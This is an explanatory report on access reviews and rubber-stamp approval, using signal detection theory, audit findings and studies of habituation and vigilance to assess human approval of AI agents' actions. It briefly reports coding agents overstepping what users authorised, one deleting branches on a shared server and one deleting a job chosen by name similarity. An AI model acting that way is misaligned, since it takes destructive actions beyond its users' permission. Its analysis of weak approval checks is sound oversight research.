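# Access reviews and rubber-stamp approval: what they show about human oversight of AI

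## How an access review works and how people approve an AI agent's actions

An access review, also called access certification or recertification, is a periodic check on who can use what inside an organisation. A manager or application owner goes through a list of access rights that staff hold and decides whether each should stay. Each item on the list is an entitlement, which is one right held by one person, such as membership of a group or permission to use the payroll application. The main purpose of the review is to find and remove excess entitlements, which are those the holder does not need or should not have under the organisation's policy.

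Reviewers revoke few of the entitlements they review. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case in which they revoked 1.2%. People who supervise AI agents (AI models that act through tools, for example by running commands or changing files) approve nearly as often. Users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of its permission requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Both arrangements exist so that a person can catch mistakes before they have consequences. A high approval rate doesn't show whether people are checking, because even a careful reviewer would approve nearly everything on a list with few errors.

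### One review, from export to audit file

Mackaden (2014), in *Law and Best Practice for a Sarbanes-Oxley Systems Review*, describes a yearly access review for a company's main business software. First, the security officer exports a spreadsheet of all current users, with the menus, programs and business units each can reach, and the human resources department supplies the job descriptions on file. Nobody can reject an entitlement that is missing from the list, so the list must be complete. In the February 2026 poll for KPMG's *Mastering IT Scoping for SOX Compliance* (2026), which covered more than 2,900 audit and risk leaders, 39% named identifying all the roles and users as their biggest difficulty with access reviews, and another 23% named the cooperation and competence of the reviewers.

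Someone then has to decide whether each user still needs the access listed. The IT department can produce the list, but guidance from the University of Pennsylvania leaves the decision to management, which is better placed to make it. Baumer and colleagues describe a mix of managers, application owners, subject experts and security administrators as reviewers; in a large organisation, hundreds of them split the review of a six-figure number of entitlements. Mackaden's first version of the review uses a central team of five specialists, which he thinks suits companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. In larger companies, the team loses track of what people do, and the heads of business units have to join.

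The reviewer gets a list, on a spreadsheet or in a dedicated tool. One line might read "J. Okafor, invoice clerk: release supplier payments," and the reviewer can keep or remove that entitlement. NEXIS 4, the commercial tool that Baumer and colleagues used in their experiment, stores one yes-or-no decision per line and asks for confirmation at the end. Mackaden's spreadsheet temporarily allows a third answer. Red means remove, green means keep, and amber means that the team must discuss the line with the security officers, until only red and green remain.

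The security officer then carries out the removals. Mackaden advises companies to plan for business downtime at this point and to expect strong requests to reverse some of the decisions. The team examines these requests and restores access where the user makes a good case. Hardly anyone complains about keeping a right they do not need, so this feedback rarely reveals access that should have been removed.

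In the last step, the team completes its report and attestation and files the final spreadsheet as evidence. The University of Pennsylvania asks system owners to keep such documentation for at least a year, or until the next review. A spreadsheet of decisions is good proof that a review took place, but it doesn't show how reviewers reached those decisions.

### How excess entitlements build up

Suppose Okafor worked in payments until the spring and then moved to invoice entry. The company gave him the access he needed for his new job but forgot to remove his old access. He can now enter an invoice from a fake supplier and pay it himself, which is why Mackaden wants different people to hold those two rights.

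Job changes are one of several sources of excess access. KPMG's *How to lessen the pain points of user access reviews* (2022) gives the example of a stand-in who receives temporary permission to approve invoices and never loses it. It also describes a dismissed employee whose login to financial data still works, and a chief financial officer who should only look up records but can also post transactions. The underlying incentive, Baumer and colleagues point out, is that organisations want work to run smoothly, so they grant too much access.

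How fast excess access accumulates depends on what happens between reviews. Schira (2018), in *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, contrasts two kinds of company. In one, an administrator removes access after receiving a form or report from human resources, and reviewers commonly find accounts of people who left long ago. In the other, a central system uses personnel records to withdraw access automatically when someone leaves or changes position, so reviewers have little left to find. Schira tracks the share of entitlements that reviewers remove. If five users hold five entitlements each and a review removes two, the share is 8%. He offers two explanations for a very low share, "extremely good controls or possible reviewer fatigue", and the percentage alone does not distinguish between them.

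### The rules that require reviews

Most organisations run these campaigns to comply with rules, and the wording of the rules affects what they check. Practitioners most often mention the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), a US law passed in 2002 after a series of corporate accounting scandals. Section 404, as Mackaden quotes it, makes management responsible for "an adequate internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting" and requires a yearly assessment of whether these work. The section does not mention access reviews. Companies hold them because they keep their accounts in software, and control over the accounts includes control over who can alter them. KPMG wrote in 2022 that the Act obliges firms to know who has access to secure data, which describes this practice more than the text of the law. The practice is firmly established but hard to get right. In KPMG's 2026 poll, 36%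 called deficient access reviews the biggest challenge in SOX compliance, the most common answer.

The rules for payment cards are far more explicit. Under Requirement 7.2.4 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), companies must review all user accounts and their privileges, including those of outside vendors, at least once every six months. They must address any inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. This was a recommendation until 31 March 2025 and is now mandatory. The council's guidance suggests that direct managers review their teams monthly and senior managers review their groups quarterly. To test compliance, an assessor reads the company's procedures, interviews the people responsible and examines the documented results. The assessor does not have to estimate how many excess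 entitlements the reviewers missed.

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, leaves most of the detail of access reviews to each organisation. Control 5.18 of the 2022 edition, as High Table reproduces it, requires organisations to provision, review, modify and remove access rights in line with their own policy, and sets no interval for reviews. According to ISMS.online's *Ensuring Secure Access*, the 2013 edition of the companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, recommended more frequent review of privileged rights, but control 5.18 in the 2022 edition does not.

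Financial regulators set intervals for access reviews. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), banks, insurers and other financial firms need a policy for updating access rights at least once a year, and at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. They must also withdraw access without undue delay when someone leaves. In New York, the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Access privileges and management* requires financial companies to review all user privileges at least annually and remove those no longer necessary. JD Supra reported that the state's regulator told companies to have this in place by 1 May 2025. Baumer and colleagues also list Basel III, the international banking accord, and MaRisk, the German rules on risk management in banks, among the regimes behind access reviews. None of the provisions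 quoted here sets a target for the share of excess entitlements that a review has to find.

### Approving an action, a plan or a finished change

People approve the work of AI agents at different points, and the point determines what they can still prevent.

The earliest and most frequent check is the permission prompt, which asks a person to approve a single action before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before it edits a file or runs a command. For an edit, the user sees a diff, which shows the old and new text side by side or line by line, and accepts or rejects the change. A looser mode accepts file edits automatically but still prompts the user about other commands. In August 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that an automatic classifier would by default replace the prompts and judge actions on its Pro,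 Max, Ultra and Team plans. Business customers who use the Enterprise plan or reach the model through cloud providers still had to turn this on.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of the kind of agent action that an approval prompt should stop. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project), and it began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Both agents were trying to help, but they went beyond what the user had authorised.

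A person who approves a plan decides earlier, and in less detail, than one who approves each action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores the project and proposes what it will do without editing the code. The person then accepts the proposal or sends it back. One answer covers many later actions, which saves a lot of clicking, but the reviewer judges a description rather than the commands themselves. Most reviewers could approve a step called "remove old branches" even though it doesn't say whether to delete the copies on the shared server.

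A person can review an agent's code after the agent finishes editing, by reading the combined diff before the change joins the main version of the program. Version control makes this possible because it stores earlier versions of files and can restore them. Anthropic's auto mode relies on it. Edits inside the project directory skip the classifier because people can review them afterwards, while a default rule blocks the agent from sending changes directly to the main branch. This kind of review suits edits that have no effect until someone uses them, but it comes too late for a command that has already deleted a shared branch or altered a live database.

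An access review is slower than all three, and it concerns an entitlement that has often existed for years and stays in force during the review. A permission prompt concerns an action the agent has not yet taken, and the agent waits for the answer. The reviewer of an entitlement also has to know what a colleague's job requires and what company policy allows, whereas a user answering a prompt compares the action with an instruction they gave, perhaps a few minutes earlier. That ought to make the prompt easier to judge, at least where the user understands what the command would do.

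### Telling a careful reviewer from a careless one

The same few quantities describe a reviewer in either setting. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are bad, meaning that a fully informed reviewer would reject them. The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, here 2%. The approval rate is the share of decided items that the reviewer approves.

A careful reviewer rejects 16 of the 20 bad items on a list and four of the 980 good ones, so she approves 98% of the list. Her catch rate, the share of bad items she rejects, is 80%. Her wrong-rejection rate, the share of good items she rejects, is 0.4%.

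A careless reviewer who has heard that auditors distrust a list without rejections might reject every fiftieth line without reading any of the list. He also ends up with 20 rejections and an approval rate of 98%. If the bad items are scattered at random, he catches an average of 0.4 bad items, and about two times in three he catches none. This is rubber-stamping, or approval without examining the item, with a few arbitrary rejections added.

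The approval rate hides the difference because it depends so little on the catch rate:

approval rate = 1 − [base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × wrong-rejection rate]

With a base rate of 2%, a reviewer who catches every bad item has an approval rate only two percentage points lower than one who catches none. But if 200 of the 1,000 items had been bad, a reviewer who rejected 20 could have caught at most 10% of the bad ones, however carefully he worked. A high approval rate is therefore strong evidence of poor reviewing only when combined with some knowledge of the base rate.

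Rejection accuracy means the catch rate (the share of bad items a reviewer rejects) and the wrong-rejection rate (the share of good items they reject) taken together. Neither rate is enough alone, because a reviewer can catch every bad item by rejecting everything, or avoid wrong rejections by approving everything. A reviewer who lowers their rejection threshold, the amount of doubt they need before rejecting an item, catches more bad items but also rejects more good ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

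Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of work on radar and hearing, separates the two things with a pair of formulas:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-rejection rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(wrong-rejection rate)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the bell-shaped normal curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2. The theory assumes that every item leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, and that her suspicion of good items and of bad items follows two normal curves of equal width. The distance between their centres is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell good items from bad ones, and larger values mean she discriminates better. The measure c is the position of her rejection threshold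 relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is zero when she misses bad items at the same rate as she rejects good ones, and it rises as she becomes more reluctant to reject.

The last column of the table shows the careful reviewer after she lowers her threshold, with her discrimination unchanged.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer (average) | Careful reviewer, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
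| Bad items rejected, of 20 | 16 | 0.4 | 19 |
| Good items rejected, of 980 | 4 | 19.6 | 32 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% | 94.9% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 2% | 95% |
| Wrong-rejection rate | 0.4% | 2% | 3.3% |
| d′ | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| c | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

She now catches three more bad items and wrongly rejects 28 more good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which neither formula measures. If the bad item is Okafor's payment right, catching it might be worth annoying many colleagues.

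The published studies use other names for these rates, and they use "false positive" to mean different things. Anthropic treats a dangerous action as the "positive" case, so its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocks (the wrong-rejection rate), and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that get through (100% minus the catch rate). Baumer and colleagues treat a granted right as positive, so their false positive is an excess entitlement. They judge a review by whether it lowers the share of excess among the remaining entitlements without lowering the accuracy of the whole assignment of rights. The careful reviewer cuts that share from 2% to 0.4%, while the careless one leaves it, on average, at 2%.

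All of these measures require knowing which items were bad, but an ordinary review records only the reviewer's answers. Even when the bad items are known, the catch rate is unreliable if there are few of them. With 20 bad items, one lucky or unlucky decision changes the rate by five percentage points.

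## What the records of real access reviews show

Few figures from real access reviews are public. The 1.2% revocation rate mentioned earlier comes from a single campaign. Groll, Kern and colleagues analysed it with the company that ran it and published the results in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (2021). The study, reprinted in full in Kern's *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (2026), gives the number of reviewers and items and the split of the decisions. The researchers also looked for approvals that were wrong.

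### One quarterly campaign

The company is European and has more than 15,000 employees, and regulations require it to review access across the whole business. In the quarterly campaign the researchers studied, 855 reviewers had 71,464 entitlements to review, held by 10,891 employees in 13 application systems.

| Decision | Items | Share of all items | Share of decided items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% | 98.7% |
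| Remove | 887 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% | |

Reviewers left almost four times as many items undecided as they removed. Groll and colleagues consider this normal for a campaign of that size, since some reviewers fall ill and others run into technical problems. They do not report what happened to the undecided access. If the company left it in place, 98.8% of the entitlements remained after the campaign.

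Baumer and colleagues compared the campaign with an estimate from ten specialists in access management. They asked the specialists what share of entitlements in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Six of the specialists were consultants, three managed access inside a company and one was an engineer. Each had between 5 and 19 years of experience. The researchers recruited them in Germany through personal and professional contacts.

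Together, the two figures put a ceiling on the catch rate. Reviewers decided 68,003 items. If 22.8% of these were excessive, the list held about 15,500 excess entitlements, and the reviewers removed only 887 entitlements of any kind. Even if every removal was correct, they caught at most 5.7% of the excess. The general rule is:

highest possible catch rate = share of decided items removed ÷ base rate

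The share removed is fixed at 1.3%, so the result depends entirely on the base rate.

| Assumed base rate | Excess entitlements among decided items | Highest possible catch rate | Fewest excess entitlements approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 890 | 100% | 0 |
| 2% | 1,360 | 65% | 470 |
| 5% | 3,400 | 26% | 2,510 |
| 10% | 6,800 | 13% | 5,910 |
| 22.8% | 15,500 | 5.7% | 14,600 |

If the specialists' figure is right, the review was nearly useless for finding excess access. If the figure is instead 2%, the reviewers found at most two thirds of the excess access, and possibly much less, because that maximum assumes that none of the 887 removals was a mistake.

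We can therefore learn little from the approval rate without knowing what share of this company's access rights were excessive, and the specialists were not estimating that. They gave a general figure in an interview, based on experience rather than a count. Their standard may also be stricter than a manager's. For example, a consultant might see a right that a clerk uses once a year as excessive, while the clerk's boss sees it as necessary. The two numbers are also not fully independent, because Kern is an author of both studies, and he and Baumer work for Nexis, which sells software for access reviews. The 22.8% figure could still be right, but it is weak evidence that these reviewers missed 94% of the excessive rights.

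Following the removal rate over several quarters wouldn't help much either. Suppose that job changes and forgotten removals create new excess equal to 1.3% of all entitlements each quarter. If reviewers catch 65% of the excess they see, the stock will settle at 2% before each review, since 65% of 2% is 1.3% and removals then balance new arrivals. If reviewers catch only 5.7%, the stock will grow for years until it reaches 22.8%, at which point they too remove 1.3% a quarter. The two companies would then have the same removal rate every quarter, with eleven times as much excess access in one as in the other. (The calculation assumes that an item missed once is as likely as any other to be caught the next time. In practice the same manager will probably miss the same item for the same reason, and the stock would grow further.)

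Schira suggests that companies establish a normal level of removals and consider reviewing less often where reviews lead to few or only minor changes. That is sensible for the company with 2% excess, but at the other company it would give poor reviewers even fewer chances to reduce its large amount of excess access.

### Looking for wrong approvals afterwards

Groll and colleagues wanted to find bad approvals without having a second person redo the whole review. Customers of a small IT security company that took part in the study had prompted the idea by asking how they could tell whether their reviewers were careful enough. Kern knew of no earlier scientific work on judging whether access review decisions were correct after they were made.

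The researchers borrowed a method from crowd labelling, in which many people sort material such as pictures of galaxies and the organisers must work out whose labels to trust. The usual check is to show several people the same picture and take the majority answer. In an access review, one person usually decides each item, so there is no majority. A method by Tomer Geva and Maytal Saar-Tsechansky simulates the missing opinions.

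It starts by training a statistical model on each reviewer's decisions. The model uses attributes of the employee and the access right, such as the employee's job function, to predict whether that reviewer would keep or remove an item, even one she never saw. It then applies all the other reviewers' models to each item in the campaign. An approval looks suspicious if too few of those models predict approval.

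The first attempt failed because the models, trained almost entirely on approvals, voted to keep almost everything. Some models were trained on a single decision, and many had no training data relevant to the access they were voting on. For example, a model trained on a marketing manager's decisions about one application had to vote on a programmer's access to another, and such models tended to vote "keep".

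Groll and colleagues then gave each vote a weight. The weight rises with the number of attributes that the item shares with the decisions behind the model. A mathematical function called a sigmoid keeps the weight very low for models with little relevant experience, and flattens out so that all reasonably experienced models have a say. The score for an approval is:

quality = total weight of the models voting "keep" ÷ total weight of all the voting models

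Suppose three models vote on one approval. Two experienced models have a weight of 0.9 each, and the third has a weight of 0.2. One experienced model votes to remove access, and the other two models vote to keep it. A simple count gives two thirds in favour of keeping, but the weighted score is 1.1 ÷ 2.0, or 55%. In their final test, the researchers flagged every approval with a score below 60%, so a person would check this one.

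That test covered one large application with 36,181 items. Reviewers had approved 34,744, removed 383 and left 1,054 undecided. The method flagged 33 of the approvals. The researchers investigated them with experts from the two companies and confirmed that 30 were wrong.

So wrong approvals do happen in a real campaign, where the decisions have consequences. The test doesn't show how common they are, because nobody rechecked the other 34,711 approvals. Thirty-three is about one approval in a thousand, but Groll and colleagues chose a strict threshold to keep the list short enough for a workshop. They expected a looser threshold to flag more approvals, with a smaller share of them wrong.

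The method also misses any unnecessary right that all reviewers routinely keep, because their models learn from those decisions and will vote to keep it too. In a company where everyone approved everything, the method would flag nothing.

If all 383 removals were correct, adding the confirmed errors means the application held at least 413 excess entitlements, and the reviewers caught at most 93% of them. Unlike the 5.7%, this ceiling is based on errors that people confirmed at the company itself. But it is far too high to be much use, because it counts only the misses that the method found.

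### The employees who had left

Four of the flagged approvals were for two people who had left the company in the previous month. Their manager knew this and marked for removal all their other access that was under review. These four rights were on the list of a system administrator, who had not heard that the two had left and approved them.

These approvals were wrong, but they weren't necessarily rubber stamps. The administrator may have read each line, seen a familiar name with a plausible access right, and made the best decision available. The experts attributed other errors to haste or to someone pressing the wrong button. Groll and colleagues don't say how many of the 30 had each cause. That breakdown would be useful because more time would help only the reviewers who were hasty, not those who lacked information.

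The company's campaign experts found cases like the administrator's especially useful because they revealed problems in the organisation as well as individual mistakes. The method found this case because two reviewers had treated the same two employees differently. If the administrator had been responsible for all of their access, there would have been no difference to detect.

### What auditors find

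Auditors look for access that should have been removed and ask why it is still there. They often start with people who have left the organization, because personnel records clearly show that their access should have ended, and nobody has to judge what a job requires.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) is the outside watchdog for the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). TIGTA (2025) found 279 people whom the IRS listed as having left but who still had access to at least one sensitive system in July 2023. That is equivalent to 0.3% of the 91,661 users authorised for such systems, and the IRS had already cut off the network access of all 279. This figure is not comparable with the specialists' 22.8%, because it counts people instead of entitlements and leaves out access that current staff hold but no longer need.

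An audit of US Customs and Border Protection illustrates how much the method of counting matters. According to FedScoop, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that all of the agency's network users, more than 76,000 people, had access to a highly privileged service account. Counting each person separately gives more than 76,000 excess entitlements, though a single correction might remove them all. The agency also failed to review and remove access properly when people left or changed jobs. ExecutiveGov reports that 20% of the sampled employee accounts stayed active too long after the employee left.

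Some audits have found faults in the review process itself. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS had no effective process for recertifying access to six systems, including the one that manages its most powerful accounts. GAO's *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) also notes that the IRS did not consistently revoke access for employees on administrative leave, in a year when its workforce shrank by about a quarter. GAO keeps the details in a restricted version, so readers of the public letter can't tell whether reviewers were careless, late or never asked. According to MeriTalk, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general found that reviewers there did not receive all the information they needed to validate access.

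These findings show that excess access remains in organisations that are supposed to review it, but rarely that a reviewer looked at it and approved it. An account can also remain because nobody listed it for review, or because someone ordered its removal and nobody carried it out.

Some reviews do work. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) examines a data platform with records on more than 360 million individual taxpayers. Some users kept their access after the IRS had withdrawn the entitlements they needed for it, because a misconfigured system failed to notify the platform's team. The team found these users in its monthly manual account review and removed them immediately. TIGTA checked the access logs and found no unauthorised access to taxpayer records.

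The second example comes from Entrust, which issues the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A system administrator left on 17 April 2025, and Entrust did not remove all of the person's access. According to an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, the next quarterly review began at 16:48 on 21 May. A reviewer found the leftover access by 17:59, and Entrust removed it at 18:21. The access had been open for 34 days, and the logs showed that nobody had used it without authorisation.

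In both cases the error was clear-cut because the person had left or no longer had the required approval. This is good evidence that people can catch such errors when they have the right records. It is much weaker evidence that they would spot a few unneeded access rights held by a current colleague.

### The 95% figure and the few seconds

Trade press articles often state that managers approve more than 95% of what they review, or decide each item in seconds. Neither figure appears to come from a published study. Many articles give no numbers at all. For instance, SecurityWeek's *Your Line of Business Hates Access Certifications* describes managers who "mindlessly approve access for everyone" but gives no data on how many do.

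The closest thing to a source for the "over 95%" figure is a conference talk, KuppingerCole's *Beyond the Rubber Stamp* (May 2026). The speaker, Lori Robinson, is a vice president at SailPoint, which sells software for managing access. She said that a typical customer's revocation rate is less than 2%, and admitted that she skims and approves the reviews for her own team. She did not say how many customers the figure covers or how SailPoint calculated it, and she was promoting an alternative that her company sells. Her figure is consistent with the European campaign, where reviewers removed 1.3% of the items they decided, so "over 95%" looks too low, if anything.

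Robinson also argued that users must have too much access, because around 85% of it comes from requests that someone approved and reviews then remove hardly any of it. That follows only if much of that access was wrong from the start or has since become unnecessary. That may well be true, but a low removal rate cannot be the evidence for it.

Speed alone doesn't prove carelessness. In Baumer and colleagues' experiment on preselected answers, participants averaged 22 minutes for 160 decisions, or about eight seconds each, and still removed most of the excess access. They had a one-page description of who needed what, which few managers have, but a manager who knows her team well might also need only a few seconds for most lines of a review.

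One vendor's case study suggests a much higher removal rate, but its wording is ambiguous. *Leading International Bank Improves Compliance Performance and Risk Posture with SailPoint* reports that a large bank cleaned up its identity data, introduced automated reviews for 29 applications and "eliminated 20% of unnecessary entitlements". Read literally, this means that the bank removed only a fifth of its unnecessary entitlements. It could also mean that the bank removed a fifth of all entitlements because they were unnecessary, which would fit the specialists' estimate. The case study gives no counts to settle this, and the clean-up, rather than the reviews, may account for some of the removals.

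Surveys add opinions but no removal rates. *Access Review Statistics* (Chowdhury, 2025) reports answers from 215 managers at US companies with 500 to 5,000 employees. The survey was conducted for Zluri, another seller of access review software. Of these managers, 96% said their reviews were "very" or "somewhat" effective at enforcing access policies. A few months later, Robinson told her audience that reviews are not a control at all. All the respondents have a say in how their companies run reviews, so they were partly judging their own work, and none of the published answers is based on a count of what the reviews missed.

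The survey is more informative about what happens after a decision. Respondents ranked changing access in each separate application as their second-biggest difficulty, and companies had automated this step the least. A "remove" in the records is therefore an instruction, and the access may remain until someone carries it out. The 887 removals in the European campaign are instructions of this kind.

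### The case for taking approvals at face value

Reviewers may instead approve most access because most of it is correct. Groll and colleagues interpret their own data this way, writing that they had expected a strong majority of approvals because most assignments are correct. Even the specialists' estimate supports this interpretation. If 15,500 of the decided entitlements were excessive and reviewers had approved every one, 77% of all approvals would still have been correct.

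Companies that withdraw access automatically, as Schira describes, should do even better, at least for people who leave or change position, if the personnel records are right. Automatic removal was either absent or incomplete at the European company, where two employees still had access weeks after leaving and a reviewer approved some of that access.

The disagreement is about the few wrong approvals, which may include nearly all of the dangerous access. Groll (2025) warns in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* that reviews create a false sense of security unless someone checks how accurately reviewers decide.

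A company could estimate roughly how many of its approvals are wrong by rechecking a fairly small random sample. If 22.8% of the decided entitlements in the European campaign were excessive, someone who rechecked 500 randomly chosen approvals would find about 110 wrong ones, compared with about ten at most if the true figure was 2%. Groll and colleagues rechecked only the approvals that their method had flagged, so they could not make this estimate.

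Such a check requires someone who knows the right answers, but Robinson thinks "nobody actually knows who needs access to what", including managers, application owners and the security department. For the 33 flagged approvals, at least, experts from the two companies reached a verdict after examining each case together.

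## How volume and the rarity of errors reduce scrutiny

The usual explanation for wrong approvals is fatigue, meaning that reviewers get so many items that they stop reading them. Schira offered it as one reason a review might remove almost nothing, and writers on AI agents use the word the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests cause "decision fatigue", which reduces scrutiny until people approve by reflex.

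At least three processes, which psychologists have studied separately, can reduce a reviewer's scrutiny. Habituation is a weaker response to a prompt after seeing it many times. The vigilance decrement is a loss of accuracy as attention declines over a long session. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets because they are rare, and it can affect someone who has just started. A reviewer may also skim without being tired, because the benefit to her doesn't justify the effort of careful reading. These causes need different remedies. A rest break, for example, might restore attention, but it won't make errors more common or careful reading less work.

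### Habituation to repeated prompts

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), measured habituation first in the brain and then in behaviour. In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner on five consecutive days and looked at 40 computer security warnings, each four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest changed colour, gained a symbol or moved. An eye tracker counted the points on each warning where a person's gaze rested. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. To separate habituation from general tiredness, the researchers mixed in pictures that nobody had seen before. Attention partly recovered overnight. Much of the habituation may happen at the first repetition. In an earlier scanning study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation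 in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a sharp drop in the brain's visual response on the second exposure.

The second experiment tested whether people also stop heeding the warnings. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. Students whose warnings always had the same style rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among those whose warnings kept changing, the rate fell from 87% to 76%.

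Neither overload nor rarity can explain this drop, because the students saw fewer than five warnings a day and 37% of the warnings were for risky apps. They may have learned that installing a risky app did them no harm, but that was equally true in both groups. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of rejecting a risky app halved about every 26 warnings when the warnings' style stayed the same, and about every 58 when it changed. After a day or more without warnings, the odds roughly doubled, though that estimate is imprecise. The analysis covers only risky apps, so it doesn't show whether the students got worse at telling risky apps from safe ones or just became more willing to install anything.

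Evidence from hospitals and clinics is less clear. Medical record systems remind clinicians that a patient is due for a vaccine or warn them that two drugs interact. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.6 million such messages to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Following a reminder is like rejecting a bad item, because in both cases the person stops and acts. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to follow any given one. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit followed 16% of them, while the others followed 27%. The number of patients or visits made no difference.

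About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats also went with a 10% drop in the likelihood of following a reminder. The drop looks like habituation, but it could also reflect good judgment. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed its later copies 88% of the time, and many of those dismissals were probably right.

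Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation directly by following six new reminders over time. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak and then a decline, and demand for that vaccine falls during the season anyway. This is weaker evidence against habituation than it seems, because the typical clinician was already getting more than 4,000 reminders a year from the same system, so a new one may have looked familiar from its first day. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial by Embi and Leonard in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

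If habituation is the problem, an organisation should show identical prompts less often, leave more time between them, and change their appearance when the risk changes. This seems more urgent for an AI agent's permission prompts than for quarterly access reviews, because a developer might see the same prompt dozens of times a day, while a manager has three months to recover between reviews.

### Decline of attention over a long session

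During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by asking Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Hundreds of studies followed, mostly in laboratories. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites one in which detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

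These results led to rules on breaks for people who screen baggage and cervical samples, but the decline may be much smaller in real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied the mammograms of more than a million women in the English screening programme. Two of 360 experts independently examined each woman's images. They worked at their own pace and took breaks when they liked. About 1% of the women had cancer.

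The experts' catch rate did not measurably change as they examined 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most experts over two hours. They sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms. The researchers could rule out harder cases coming first as the explanation, because in half of the trial the two experts went through the images in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern.

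In signal detection terms, the experts became more reluctant to flag a case but no worse at telling cancers from healthy scans. Their initial threshold for flagging was so low that they missed few extra cancers when they raised it. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a similar but more worrying pattern. Over the first 100 cases of a session, false alarms fell by 19% and detected cancers by 5%. The English estimate is also compatible with some decline, since at the pessimistic end of its margin of error, the odds of catching a cancer would be about a fifth lower at the 200th woman than at the first.

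Results from real baggage screening are similar. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recount that screeners who could work for up to an hour found as many simulated weapons and other threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Both groups were trained, and a miss in their job could kill someone. A manager reviewing access rights can take breaks but is probably less motivated, so her attention may fade sooner.

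The obvious remedies are to limit how long a session lasts or to let reviewers stop and resume when they choose. For mammography, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting reviewers choose. They argue that compulsory breaks do harm, because the experts raised more false alarms each time they restarted.

### Missing things because they are rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first studied this effect in visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. In their 2005 experiment, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

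Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting a target. Many replications support the second claim. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, where 0.8 conventionally counts as a large effect. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Small studies reported the largest shifts, so the true average is probably lower.

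The rise in misses from 7% to 30% in Wolfe's figures, with discrimination unchanged, means that the threshold moved by about 0.95 on the z scale. Suppose the same shift happens to the careful reviewer with the lower threshold, who caught 19 of 20 bad entitlements and wrongly rejected 32 of 980 good ones. She now catches only 15 of the bad ones but wrongly rejects only three good ones, so her total mistakes fall from 33 to eight. A reviewer who just wants to make few mistakes will therefore raise their threshold when bad items are rare. This is harmful only because missing a bad item usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting a good one.

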